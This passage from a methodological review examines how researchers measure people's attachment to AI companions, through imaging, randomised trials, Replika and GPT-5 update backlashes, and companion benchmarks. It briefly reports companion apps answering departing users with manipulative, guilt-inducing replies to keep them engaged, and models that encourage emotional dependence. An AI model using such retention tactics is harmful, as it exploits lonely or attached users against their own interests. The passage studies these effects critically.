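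Research on conversations between people offers only partial help. Many of those studies use hyperscanning, which records two people's brains at once to look for activity that rises and falls together. A review by Berni and colleagues (2026) identified four properties that make the method especially worthwhile: the partners respond to each other in real time, information passes both ways, the exchange is unpredictable, and nobody can reproduce it exactly. Few of the studies had all four. A conversation with a chatbot can have them too, but hyperscanning can't be used because the chatbot has no brain to record.

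Researchers have recorded people's brain activity during live games against AI, and one experiment shows how easily other differences can affect the comparison with a human opponent. In *Comparison of the Effects of Interaction with Intentional Agent and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghalavand, Hatami and colleagues, 2024), 50 men played computer tennis against a human and against the computer. The researchers recorded from six places on the forehead and temples with near-infrared spectroscopy and analysed data from 45 of the men. The men's brain activity differed between opponents mainly at one place and in one frequency range.

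But the human opponent was physically present, and the computer had no body. The scoring also differed, because the result of the match counted against a human, whereas each man was trying to beat the computer's score. Either the opponent's presence or the scoring could explain the difference in brain activity. The researchers also examined four frequency bands at each of the six places. Without a correction for these 24 comparisons, about one would be expected to reach the usual significance threshold by chance.

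Ghalavand and colleagues built on earlier scans of people playing rock-paper-scissors and similar games. In one fMRI experiment, the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, among other regions, were more active when people played against a human than against a computer that moved at random. Researchers associate these two regions with thinking about other people's minds. Such activity might show that a player takes the opponent to have a mind, but it doesn't by itself show attachment, because people also think about the minds of rivals they dislike.

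Comparing a human with an AI is also difficult because people generally respond to the two differently even when they have no bond with either. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covered 162 studies of matched interactions. Participants saw artificial agents as less competent, less likeable and less socially present than humans. If Ines's brain responded more to a friend than to Rowan, this general difference might be the reason.

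People's beliefs about their partner also matter. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 492 people had text conversations designed to build closeness between strangers. In emotionally engaging conversations, AI partners created more closeness than human ones, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. Łukasik and Gut describe another experiment in which people made more generous offers to an AI opponent if they had read that it was emotional.

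Hiding what the partner is would create other problems. Rubo and Neumann (2025), in *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?*, discuss deception in such experiments and demand characteristics, cues that lead participants to behave as they think the researchers want. A participant who suspects deception may spend the session trying to work out whether she is talking to a machine.

For Ines, the best control is therefore another AI, and she should know it is one. It could run on the same model as Rowan, reply at the same speed and discuss the same subject. It would also need a summary of the facts Rowan has about her, or she might respond more to Rowan just because he remembers her sister's name. She might be uncomfortable that an unfamiliar AI has this information, so the researcher should ask her afterwards how she felt about both conversations.

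### Remembering and imagining

Recall needs no picture, voice or keyboard, so Ines and Vera could do the same task. Each would remember an occasion with her companion while in the scanner. The main difficulty is that some memories are more vivid than others, and some people have much better mental imagery. A strong response might mean that Ines remembers last night's conversation unusually well.

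Her control memory should be as pleasant, recent and vivid as her memory of Rowan, and it should also be of a text conversation, for example with a friend. A memory of a seaside holiday with her husband would involve places, sounds and physical contact that a memory of typing to Rowan does not. Some of her memories of Rowan may be of things that happened only in a story they wrote together, such as a weekend in Lisbon. The natural comparison for those memories is a scene from a novel she enjoyed.

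AI companions do have one practical advantage here, which is that the conversations are recorded. Nobody can check what happened when a man recalls a walk with his girlfriend, but a researcher could select events from Ines's chat history with Rowan and confirm that she was remembering a real exchange.

Imagination is more flexible than memory because a researcher can ask about things that have not happened, including the loss of the companion. Ines might imagine that Rowan had gone for good, and then that she had lost an equally useful app. But the scan would record only her response to an imagined loss, and people who picture disasters well might respond strongly to both scenarios.

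### A virtual character beside a boyfriend

The imaging study that comes closest to comparing love for an AI with love for a person used recall. *Falling in love with AI virtual agents* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with female students in China. Hedrih (2026) describes both in *Brain scans shed light on why women develop romantic feelings for AI*.

The first experiment involved no brain imaging. The researchers divided 117 women into four groups of about 29 and introduced them to a male virtual character, either attractive or less attractive, who played an empathetic former friend. In the interactive groups, a language model wrote his side of a conversation that included mutual support and romantic confessions. The other groups only read a text.

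Women who talked with the attractive character reported the most romantic interest. When he was less attractive, conversation made no difference. This is a problem for the subtraction method, because if looks change the effect of a conversation, subtracting the response to another attractive face will not remove the influence of looks. The experiment with on-screen teachers had a similar result at one recording site, where a human voice produced more activity than a machine voice only when the teacher was animated, not human. Researchers would have to vary looks and conversation separately, as Jin and colleagues did in their first experiment.

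The second experiment recorded the brain activity of 42 women who had boyfriends. All the virtual characters were attractive this time, but some were more interactive than others. The researchers also used photographs of the boyfriends, and the women recalled both the characters and their boyfriends during the recording.

According to the paper's abstract, high interactivity increased activity in visual association areas, the primary somatosensory cortex (which processes touch), the angular gyrus, the subcentral area and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and reduced it in the supramarginal gyrus. The abstract does not name the imaging technique, and Hedrih calls it only "a specialized brain imaging technique". All the listed regions are in the cortex, so either near-infrared spectroscopy or fMRI could have produced the list. The difference matters because, of the two, only fMRI could have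 detected a response in the deep reward regions.

Hedrih writes that highly interactive AI triggers neural patterns "very similar" to those of real-world romantic love. The brain regions listed in the abstract do not support that claim, because they show how interactivity affected the women's responses to a character, not how closely those responses matched their response to a boyfriend. One aim given in the abstract is to differentiate romantic relationships with AI from real ones.

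Some similarity would be unsurprising in any case. Remembering a boyfriend and remembering a virtual character both involve picturing a man and recalling something he said. Remembering a dentist would share much of this. To test for a resemblance to love, the researchers would need to compare two differences:

(boyfriend − male friend) and (interactive character − equally familiar character).

The first difference removes some of the brain activity shared by thoughts of any man the woman knows well. The second removes some of the activity shared by thoughts of any virtual character. If the two remaining patterns matched closely, and neither matched the pattern for a favourite singer or a good meal, the claim of similarity would be much stronger.

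Hedrih also reports that the researchers suspect the women projected their feelings onto the character, because the supramarginal gyrus helps people distinguish their own emotions from those of others. This is possible, but it is a reverse inference from one region. The region is also involved in processing the sounds of words, and women who had talked with a character may have remembered his words differently from women who had read a text.

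Even with better controls, a character from a laboratory session would not be a fair match for a boyfriend. The women had met the character only briefly, but they had a real relationship with their boyfriend and had probably held his hand, met his friends and argued with him. If a full attachment takes about two years to form, no woman could have been fully attached to the character, and some may not yet have been fully attached to their boyfriend. Student relationships vary a good deal in length. *Romantic Partners with Mismatched Relationship Satisfaction Showed Greater Interpersonal Neural Synchrony*, an imaging study of 17 student couples in Singapore, included relationships that had lasted from 4 to 158 weeks.

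A man the woman had just met would be a closer match for the character. *Interpersonal neural synchronization could predict the outcome of mate choice* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues) combined speed-dating with near-infrared recording of both people, which shows that researchers can study such meetings. A woman could talk to a man for ten minutes and to a virtual character for ten, then recall each conversation. This would be a reasonable way to compare first attraction. To compare attachments, researchers would need women who had been with an AI companion for about as long as with their boyfriend.

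### Two cartoon greetings

Takemoto and Sugiura (2026), in *Neural responses to virtual avatars are shaped by user preference*, studied an even earlier stage, the first five seconds. Participants in an fMRI scanner watched cartoon avatars, one at a time, say in Japanese that it was nice to meet them and that they should enjoy chatting. After each of the 32 pairs, the participant chose which avatar to talk to, but no conversation followed.

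Forty-four people took part. The researchers excluded two whose heads had moved more than 3 millimetres, leaving 42 for the brain analysis, and another five with missing answers, leaving 37 for the analysis of ratings. The left middle and superior temporal gyri were more active while participants watched the avatars they later chose. No region was more active for the avatars they rejected.

This comparison has two strengths. All the avatars used the same words and the same kinds of facial expression, and each participant's own choices determined which avatars counted as chosen. One participant could choose an avatar that another rejected. To the extent that tastes differed, this balanced physical features between the chosen and rejected avatars.

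But the participants also rated the chosen avatars as nicer, more natural, more lifelike, warmer and more approachable. The largest difference was in how much participants liked the avatars. They also rated the chosen avatars as slightly more attractive, though that difference was not significant after correction for the number of ratings. Any of these qualities could have contributed to the brain response, and so could attention, since people may look and listen more carefully when an avatar appeals to them. The superior temporal gyrus contains the auditory cortex, and the middle temporal gyrus was one of the regions that responded to a change of voice in the experiment with on-screen teachers.

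Takemoto and Sugiura write that their results "do not permit direct inferences about specific psychological processes", and they describe the experiment as a study of early preference, not of sustained interaction. Their findings are most useful to attachment researchers as a warning against mistaking preference for attachment. If Ines's left temporal lobe responded more to Rowan's portrait than to another avatar's, she might simply prefer Rowan's portrait, as these participants preferred some cartoons after five seconds.

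They also found that people who scored higher on openness to experience, a personality trait, had less activity in a frontal region and a cingulate region when they watched the avatars they chose, with correlations of −.52 and −.57. The correlations are probably exaggerated, because the researchers searched the brain for places where activity was associated with openness and then calculated the correlations at those places in the same data. This favours places where chance had strengthened the association. Still, the result is a reason to compare each user's response to a companion with their own response to a control, and not to assume that the person with the stronger response has the stronger bond.

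### No scans of established users

No published study appears to have scanned people while they looked at, talked to or thought about their own established AI companion. The participants in both of these experiments responded to characters that the researchers had supplied. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) examines children's brain activation, but its subject is how human the chatbot seems to them. Evidence of attachment is also lacking beyond imaging. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which concluded that the studies fall short of showing true attachment.

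A first scan of established users could reasonably use short messages whose wording stays the same while the named author changes. Vera could take part without a picture of Theodore, and Ines would not have to choose among her portraits of Rowan. Reading a sentence requires little movement, so the researcher could use fMRI and examine the reward regions as well as the cortex. If Ines responded more when she believed Rowan had written the words, his looks, his voice and the wording could not easily explain the difference. But she might respond the same way to any chatbot she knew well and liked, so the other named author should be a chatbot she also enjoys talking to but would not mind losing.

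## What people do: experiments, and reactions when an AI changes

People give up more when they spend free time talking to a chatbot than when they tick a box about feeling close to it. Measuring behaviour also avoids problems with wording, because nobody has to interpret "close" or "my AI". But researchers still have to work out why people acted as they did. Ainsworth warned in 1969 that anxiety and stress affect every behaviour that might count as a sign of attachment. Politeness, habit and curiosity also affect what people do with chatbots.

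### Changing how the AI behaves

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults, making an AI warmer or colder and recording how its users responded. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

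The researchers controlled the model's manner with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to its internal activity as it processed text. Adding the vector made the model "relationship-seeking", so that it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and gradually told the user more about itself. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions, from −1 (the coldest) to +1 (the warmest). Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. When the researchers simulated users asking for a different manner, the steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while those with written instructions shifted by about four points.

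Chance also decided whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

Participants rated the relationship-seeking and distant versions almost equally helpful, with a difference of 0.2 points out of 100. The trial therefore changed the AI's social manner without noticeably changing how useful people found it. This is close to what the causal account of validity requires, so the groups' answers did not differ simply because one AI gave better advice.

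Each Friday, participants rated statements that the researchers used as markers of attachment.

| Measure | What people rated, from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking minus distant | Another reason to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Sadness that their conversations with the AI were "finished this week" | +6.0 | An enjoyable routine has stopped |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected, and that the AI understood them | +10.3 | The AI is good at paraphrasing |
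| Reliance | Wishing to discuss problems between sessions; using its information or advice | +2.7 | The advice was sound |
| Self-disclosure | Feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | Trust in the study's confidentiality |

Only the first measure directly matches one of the four markers of attachment. Wanting to discuss problems between sessions is close to the safe haven marker, but Kirk and colleagues combined it with having used the AI's information, which the accountant who looks up tax rules could also report. Conversations about personal matters raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as the relationship-seeking manner did.

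Every group earned the same £12 an hour plus bonuses, so losing paid work can't account for the six-point difference, though it may have caused some of the sadness. Liking is a better rival explanation, because people found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging on average, and we are usually sorry when something engaging stops. Liking and attachment also both peaked at the moderately warm version (+0.5) and were lower at +1.

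### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk and colleagues argue against that explanation by pointing to what happened over time. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a gambler may crave the next bet while enjoying betting less and less.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the distant one. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people found the relationship-seeking AI a little less engaging and the distant one more so. Separation distress, meaning sadness at the end of the week, rose by about two points a week in every group, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking AI. This suggests that separation distress reflects more than liking, because it rose even among people who were enjoying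 the AI less.

However, the meaning of the question changed during the study. In the first three weeks, conversations that were "finished this week" would start again on Monday, but in the fourth week they ended for good. Kirk and colleagues report that the final week drove the rise. Someone whose feelings had not changed since the first Friday could still have given a higher rating on the last Friday, because the question was now about a permanent ending. The question therefore lacks measurement invariance between weeks, and the rise is weak evidence that attachment was growing. The faster rise with relationship-seeking AI is stronger evidence, since everyone faced the same ending, but it only narrowly reached statistical significance (p = .045).

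Perceived understanding, by contrast, fell by 1.7 points a week, and it fell faster with relationship-seeking AI. A researcher would therefore conclude that attachment had grown if they measured it by distress, but that it had shrunk if they measured it by feeling understood. Fraley and Shaver had the same difficulty with the strength of bonds between people.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and separation distress had risen or fallen. For 23%, distress had risen while liking fell, which the paper calls a sign of dependency forming. This pattern was more common with relationship-seeking AI, with one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. But the sorting ignored the size of the changes and relied on the same question about sadness. Sadness at an ending is also a doubtful measure of wanting, since a person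 may be sad to leave a holiday and have no urge to go back.

Asking people about their future behavior comes closer to measuring wanting. After four weeks, people who had talked with relationship-seeking AI rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship. But they may want companionship from any AI, and attachment requires a particular one.

The results for memory raise the same doubt. If people were becoming attached to one irreplaceable partner, a shared history should matter. Participants noticed whether their AI remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 with the memory feature and 33 without it. Yet memory made little difference to most outcomes. Perhaps four weeks is too short for a shared history to matter, which would fit the estimate that a full attachment takes about two years to form. Or people may have been responding to a warm manner that any chatbot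 could provide.

### What a goodbye measures

Kirk and colleagues ended with a test of behaviour to reduce their reliance on ratings. They told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them choose between leaving immediately and staying to say goodbye to the AI. Pay was fixed, so anyone who stayed did so on their own time. About 44% stayed. Separation distress averaged 65.6 among those who stayed and 35.9 among those who left.

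That is a large difference, and because people gave something up to say goodbye, it is more convincing evidence than another rating would be. But some people must have stayed for reasons other than attachment. Some may have been polite, as many of us are when we say goodbye to a taxi driver. Others may have been curious about how a program responds to being told it will be shut down, or wanted a tidy end to a month's work. Some may have felt sorry for it, which would be caregiving rather than attachment. And someone who was attached might have left quickly because a farewell would hurt.

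The trial with a single conversation gives a rough idea of how common these other reasons are. After a month, 44% of people said goodbye, which is odds of .79. Those odds were 2.02 times as high as after one conversation, so the odds after one conversation were .39, or about 28% of people. Attachment can hardly explain why these people gave up time to say goodbye to a chatbot they had met that day. The increase from 28% to 44% might include some attachment, but it might also reflect the ordinary courtesy we show to anyone we have dealt with for a month. People were also not randomly assigned to the two trials.

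Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version of the AI, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so the overall difference between relationship-seeking and distant AI was not significant. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about the AI afterwards, perhaps because they had hoped for a kinder reply. The figure for the other versions was 2% to 3.5%.

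Goodbyes are less common outside the laboratory. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that De Freitas and colleagues found that about 11% to 20% of companion-app users said an explicit goodbye, depending on the data. These were everyday departures, so the figures are not directly comparable with Kirk's. When users announced that they were leaving, more than 37% of the conversations included at least one manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt. In De Freitas's account of this work, such replies made people in the general population stay engaged for longer. The time users stayed after a goodbye would therefore reflect the app's tactics as well as their feelings.

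### Heavy use in a randomised trial

Time spent with a chatbot is easy to record, but it may not be a sign of attachment or a cause of harm. Cathy Fang and colleagues recorded it in a four-week randomised study of 981 people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They assigned participants to text or voice conversations and to different kinds of topic. They measured emotional dependence with the ADS-9, a nine-item version of the Affective Dependence Scale, which other researchers had written about dependence on people. A separate questionnaire covered problematic use of chatbots.

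According to Lakhan, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness or on how much people socialised. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use.

Random assignment doesn't help to explain those links, because the researchers didn't assign the extra minutes of use. If lonely participants talk to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day because their evenings are empty, while sociable ones talk for five, heavy users will be lonelier even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. A divorce may lead a woman to talk to the chatbot more, feel more dependent on it and see fewer friends. Lakhan adds that the study had no group without AI, so it can't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot.

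The dependence score comes from a scale about needing another person, which raises the same questions as the reworded questionnaires about partners. The score also does not show whether an equally good chatbot would have served the user as well.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include a group without AI. For 21 days, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. People who saw more human qualities in the chatbot reported that it affected their relationships more, but the study did not randomise how human it seemed. Studies of separation distress would benefit from a similar word-game group, because people who play a pleasant game every day for three weeks may also miss it when it stops. Researchers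 would then need a bond to explain only the distress beyond that level.

### Following users for a month or a year

Continued use may be a weak sign of attachment, even though people stay near those they are attached to. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later, by which time 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. People for whom chatting had been a bigger part of daily life at the start were more likely to have continued, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation of intensity. Neither confiding in the chatbot nor using the app mainly for companionship predicted who continued.

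If companionship and confiding were signs of attachment, we would expect them to predict who keeps using the app. Habit explains the result more easily. But only 37% of the original sample answered the second survey, and people who had lost interest in the app may also have been less willing to answer questions about it.

Changes over the year are hard to measure because one of the questions changed. The first survey asked users to choose one main reason for chatting from four. The second let them rate each reason separately, so people could report using the app for both fun and company. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model classify users' own descriptions of the relationship, which avoids the change of format. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number describing some kind of companionship rose from 173 to 217. But the share describing a "supportive companion" rose only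 from 40.2% to 42.3%, so much of the rise came from people mentioning more kinds of use.

The same study found that people who were more socially engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. Because all three measures came from the follow-up survey, they can't show whether chatbots displaced friends or whether people with fewer friends to see turned to chatbots.

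*How AI Companionship Develops*, a shorter study, was a harder test of the questionnaires. For four weeks, 110 people who already had an AI companion talked once a week with a plain chatbot called Study Bot and rated it after each conversation. At first, these ratings differed from their ratings of their own companions, but by the third week the two sets had begun to converge.

The researchers present this as good news, because it suggests that a laboratory chatbot can stand in for a real companion. But it also raises doubts about whether the ratings measure attachment. If Ines's ratings of a plain chatbot came to match her ratings of Rowan after three conversations, either the questions would fail to measure what makes Rowan irreplaceable to her, or he would be easier to replace than she thinks. Her own habits could also explain the match. People who tend to see minds in machines, or to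 choose high numbers, will do so for both chatbots, and the study found that people's ratings of their own companions strongly predicted their ratings of Study Bot.

### When a company changes the companion

Researchers can't ethically take away Ines's companion to see whether she grieves. But companies change their products without asking users, and two such changes have served as natural experiments.

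On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, and some ChatGPT users found their companions less warm or familiar.

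*Mourning the Loss of AI Companions* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) covers both events, using 54,861 online posts and seven surveys with 1,452 people in total. In De Freitas's summary, both changes provoked a backlash, but Replika users showed more sadness, used more language suggesting poor mental health and more often wrote that their companion was completely gone. Users of either product who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to want the old one back.

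The last finding is partly circular, because someone who writes that she has lost her husband will probably also write that she wants him back. The contrast between the products is also hard to interpret, because Replika attracts people who want a companion, while most people use ChatGPT for other things. The products also changed in different ways, since Replika's companions began refusing intimacy, while ChatGPT switched to a new model.

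Even so, these events are evidence of what users were attached to. Replika users mourned even though the app, its name and the company stayed the same, as did the portrait and name each user had chosen for their companion. A bond with the app or brand alone would not produce that reaction, so the way the companion behaved must have mattered. ChatGPT users also kept the same app and company. OpenAI then made older models available again, but Futurism's *404 Boyfriends* reports that some users said their companions were still different, even though the model had the right name.

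Neither event shows whether people missed the persona or the model version, because from the user's point of view both changed together. Replika's reversal in March could have helped, since distress that ended as soon as the old behaviour returned would have suggested that people missed the behaviour. But *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), which analyses Replika posts in detail, used only posts from January and February.

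### Grief, a lost feature or a bad purchase

Erotic role-play was part of a paid subscription, so the simplest explanation for the anger is that customers had lost something they had paid for. In Replika communities, posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 before the change to 321 after it, while posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. Someone who wanted a refund could also have been grieving. Sadness was the most common negative emotion, but its lead over anger and fear was not statistically significant.

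The loss of a feature does not explain all the complaints, because users who had never paid for role-play also complained that their Replika's personality had changed. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. Of these, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described the companion as lost altogether. To check whether people simply post more complaints in February or after any update, the researchers also looked at the same weeks of 2022 and at another Replika update in June 2023. Negative posts had not increased in either case.

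The number of posts is a poor guide to how many users were upset. Negative posts rose sixfold, from about 23 a day to 141, but total posts rose fourfold, from 93 to 374, so the negative share rose from about 25% to 38%. Angry users may post repeatedly, and contented users have little reason to visit a forum during a crisis. The software also counted more "joyful" posts after the change, but many of these were mislabelled jokes, irony or fond memories of the old companion.

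A person whose chat history disappears may mourn it as she would a lost diary, even if she was never attached to the chatbot that helped write it. Lakhan asks researchers to distinguish distress over a broken relationship from frustration with lost data, poorer performance or reduced access.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of AI companions that had changed or disappeared. The studies describe separation distress, depressive symptoms and talk of death. None was a randomised trial, and the review included only studies of disruption, so it can't show how many users had little reaction. Some users exported their chats and rebuilt the companion elsewhere, while others refused to talk to any chatbot again. Rebuilding is fairly good evidence of a bond with a particular persona. Avoiding all chatbots might come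 from grief, but it might also come from distrust of the companies.

### Imagined losses

With surveys, researchers can reach people who do not post online and ask about mourning and disappointment separately. In one study, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their Replika no longer existed, and then the same for a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car, and for a pet. Participants rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be before they answered the questions about mourning, so that they would not use those questions to express mere annoyance.

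| Imagined loss | Disappointment, out of 100 | Mourning, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 81 | 75 |
| Replika | 75 | 64 |
| Favourite brand | 64 | 47 |

Replika and a favourite app both scored 75 for disappointment. Replika scored higher than the app for mourning, and only a pet scored higher than Replika. This is some of the best discriminant evidence in the field, because the same people's answers separated disappointment from mourning, which look alike in an angry post.

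The study is still limited because the researchers recruited through Replika's official forums, with help from the company's chief executive, and asked participants to imagine the losses. Frequency of use explained more of the variation in mourning (17%) than the type of loss did (6%). The type of loss still mattered after the researchers adjusted for frequency, but they did not make this adjustment when comparing Replika directly with the other losses, so some of Replika's lead over a favourite car may be due to daily contact.

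Two further experiments asked users of various companion apps to imagine an update. In the first, with 320 users, some imagined that their companion had become cold and rejected them. Their average mourning score was 51 out of 100, compared with 8 among people told that nothing had changed. The average was 39 when the company also offered a way back to the original. A cold companion is also a worse product, so this experiment does not rule out lost function as the reason for the mourning.

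The second study does better because the changes it described took nothing away. Some of its 302 users imagined that their companion now understood language much better, and others imagined that it could talk with thousands of people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Both groups agreed that the app had become more capable. Mourning averaged 14 with no change, 21 with better language and 40 when the companion loved other people. People can therefore predict that they would mourn after an upgrade, which is hard to explain as the loss of a useful tool. Jealousy would explain some of the mourning, though, and someone can be jealous of a partner who has not changed in any other way.

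In both experiments, people mourned more when they thought the companion was no longer the same one. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey from the time of the real Replika change that found the same pattern. This supports the idea that users care about a particular companion. But a grieving person may say "he isn't himself any more" to express grief, so the questions about mourning and identity may partly measure the same feeling.

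An offer to restore the companion may also work differently in practice. *"Death" of a Chatbot* found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. They may report less mourning because they have not accepted that anything has ended. Under attachment theory, these attempts would count as separation distress, which a scale that measured only mourning would miss.

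### Scoring the AI's side of the conversation

Conversation logs record what people did with an AI, without relying on memory or imagination. They can show whether Ines writes to Rowan more on bad days than on good ones, which is close to a test of whether she uses Rowan as a safe haven, but they don't record whether she called her sister first. Logs also contain little separation distress, because the companion is still available.

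Many analyses of logs examine the AI's conduct. One study, described in *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), sorted 35,390 excerpts from Replika conversations into types of harm, such as harassment and verbal abuse. This is useful for judging a product, but it doesn't show how attached users are, since one user may be deeply attached to a companion that never harasses anyone and another may delete a companion the day after it harasses her.

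Benchmarks test models without human users. INTIMA, by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, sends models 368 single messages of the kind that users of AI companions write. It classifies each reply as encouraging companionship, keeping a boundary or neutral, and encouraging replies were the most common. CoMPASS uses whole conversations, in which another AI plays one of four invented people, such as a 58-year-old widower looking for something to do. Depending on the conversation, the character grows steadily more attached to the model, treats it as human, depends on it for decisions, or does all three. Two AI systems, one of which also plays the user, score every reply on seven signals from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the bond).

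Singh and colleagues tested eight models in 800 conversations. Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for a version of Grok. The two judges ranked the models almost identically, but they disagreed about what counts as keeping a boundary. One gave a score of 0 to 52% of replies and the other to only 9%, and they reached opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons.

Even with better judges, CoMPASS would not be a measure of attachment, and it isn't presented as one. The widower doesn't exist, so no bond can cause the scores to vary. The scores describe what a model does when someone behaves as though attached. A researcher could use them to choose which models to study, or to describe what a group of users had experienced, and then measure attachment in the users themselves. The models with the highest scores may not have the most attached users. In Kirk's trial,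 people became less attached to the most relationship-seeking version than to the moderate one.

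## What sound measurement of bonds with AI would need

This section proposes requirements for measuring people's attachment to an AI well. Some parts come from published work, and those without a named source are new and untried. Each requirement has a test that a questionnaire could fail, and researchers should decide what counts as failure before they see any data.

### A stated target

A study needs to specify what each participant is rating and record its state at the time. Inserting the companion's name into every item, as Banks did, is a good start. The record should also cover the app, the model and its version, what the AI can remember, and whether the participant types, speaks or sees a picture. Smaller features matter too. Yuan and colleagues found that a companion could keep its character and history after a move and still seem different because it no longer sent messages first.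 The same instructions could also produce unfamiliar behaviour on another model.

Participants often can't say which version they use, and *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that users can't see a record of what an update changed. Even a correct version number may not be enough, since Reddit users report that companions drift within a single version. Researchers could have participants ask their companion the same five harmless questions at each stage of the study and compare the answers.

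The questionnaire should ask which kind of continuity matters to people rather than assume it. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) separates continuity of character from continuity of the bearer, meaning whatever system produces the character. It argues that people may be attached to a character without caring where the boundaries of the system lie. A follow-up question could ask a user, Ines, whether she would accept the same character, Rowan, from a different system.

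To test the wording, researchers could ask participants to write down who or what they had been rating, and ask them again two weeks later. If more than one in ten describe something other than the stated target, or change their answer, the wording has failed.

### A separate score for each marker

The questionnaire should have items on proximity, separation distress, safe haven and secure base, and it should report four scores without adding them up. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, argue against a single scale of strength because the parts of a bond can occur separately. They ask four questions about a person and an artificial agent:

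1. Is there a lasting tie that matters to the person, who seeks contact and is distressed by a real interruption?
2. Does the person prefer this agent to a matched alternative?
3. Does the agent regulate the person's bodily or emotional state, for example by reducing a stress response?
4. Does the person use it as a safe haven and a secure base?

An attachment requires a yes to the first, second and fourth questions. Researchers can also answer any of these "not tested", which is different from "not met". If Rowan has never been unavailable, Ines's low score for missing him should count as "not tested". Khan and Blagrove applied their procedure to a sample of published studies and found that none had established an attachment.

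Each marker's score should predict the matching behaviour. For the safe haven marker, participants could report what had happened and whom they had contacted by answering short phone prompts several times a day for two weeks. High scorers should turn to their companion more after bad events than after dull ones, and choose it over other AIs. Khan and Blagrove also require evidence that the person sought the agent out, not only that it calmed them.

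To test for a secure base, they suggest giving people an insoluble puzzle under one of four conditions: their own agent is absent, present but silent, or present and encouraging, or an unfamiliar agent is present but silent. If their own agent is a secure base, people should persist longer whenever it is present, but not when the unfamiliar agent is. This is harder to arrange for a text-only companion, because its silent presence is just an open window on a screen. The experiment should also include a condition with a friend, because De Freitas notes that studies of this marker rarely compare an AI's benefits with those of other support.

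### Interviews about the items

Before the main study, about 20 people should answer the questionnaire aloud and explain each rating. Some should be emotionally involved with an AI, and others should use one heavily for work. Two people who do not know the ratings would then sort the explanations into those about a bond and those about something else, such as good advice. An item fails if many people who agree with it give reasons unrelated to a bond.

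Expert review can't replace these interviews. Four experts reviewed Banks's draft items, but the final scale includes "is collaborative", which describes a useful tool as well as a companion.

### Separating attachment from what resembles it

The same participants should complete short measures of usefulness, habit, dependence and belief that the AI has feelings. De Freitas would add a measure of caregiving. He predicts that feeling responsible for an AI, or guilty about leaving it, helps explain why people replace human company with it, even after accounting for attachment. Testing this could show whether caregiving is separate from attachment.

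Measuring people's beliefs about AI consciousness requires at least two questions. Kirk and colleagues asked people how conscious AI assistants seem and, separately, whether they really are conscious. Answers to the first question correlated only about .3 with answers about whether AI really is conscious or can feel, so people can find an AI lifelike without believing that it has a mind.

Researchers should be careful about adjusting statistically for these beliefs. In Kirk's trial, people who had used the relationship-seeking AI for a month rated AI 11 points out of 100 higher on seeming conscious, and 5 points higher on being conscious, than people who had used the distant version. If becoming attached to Rowan also makes Ines more inclined to think he has feelings, adjusting for that belief could remove part of the attachment.

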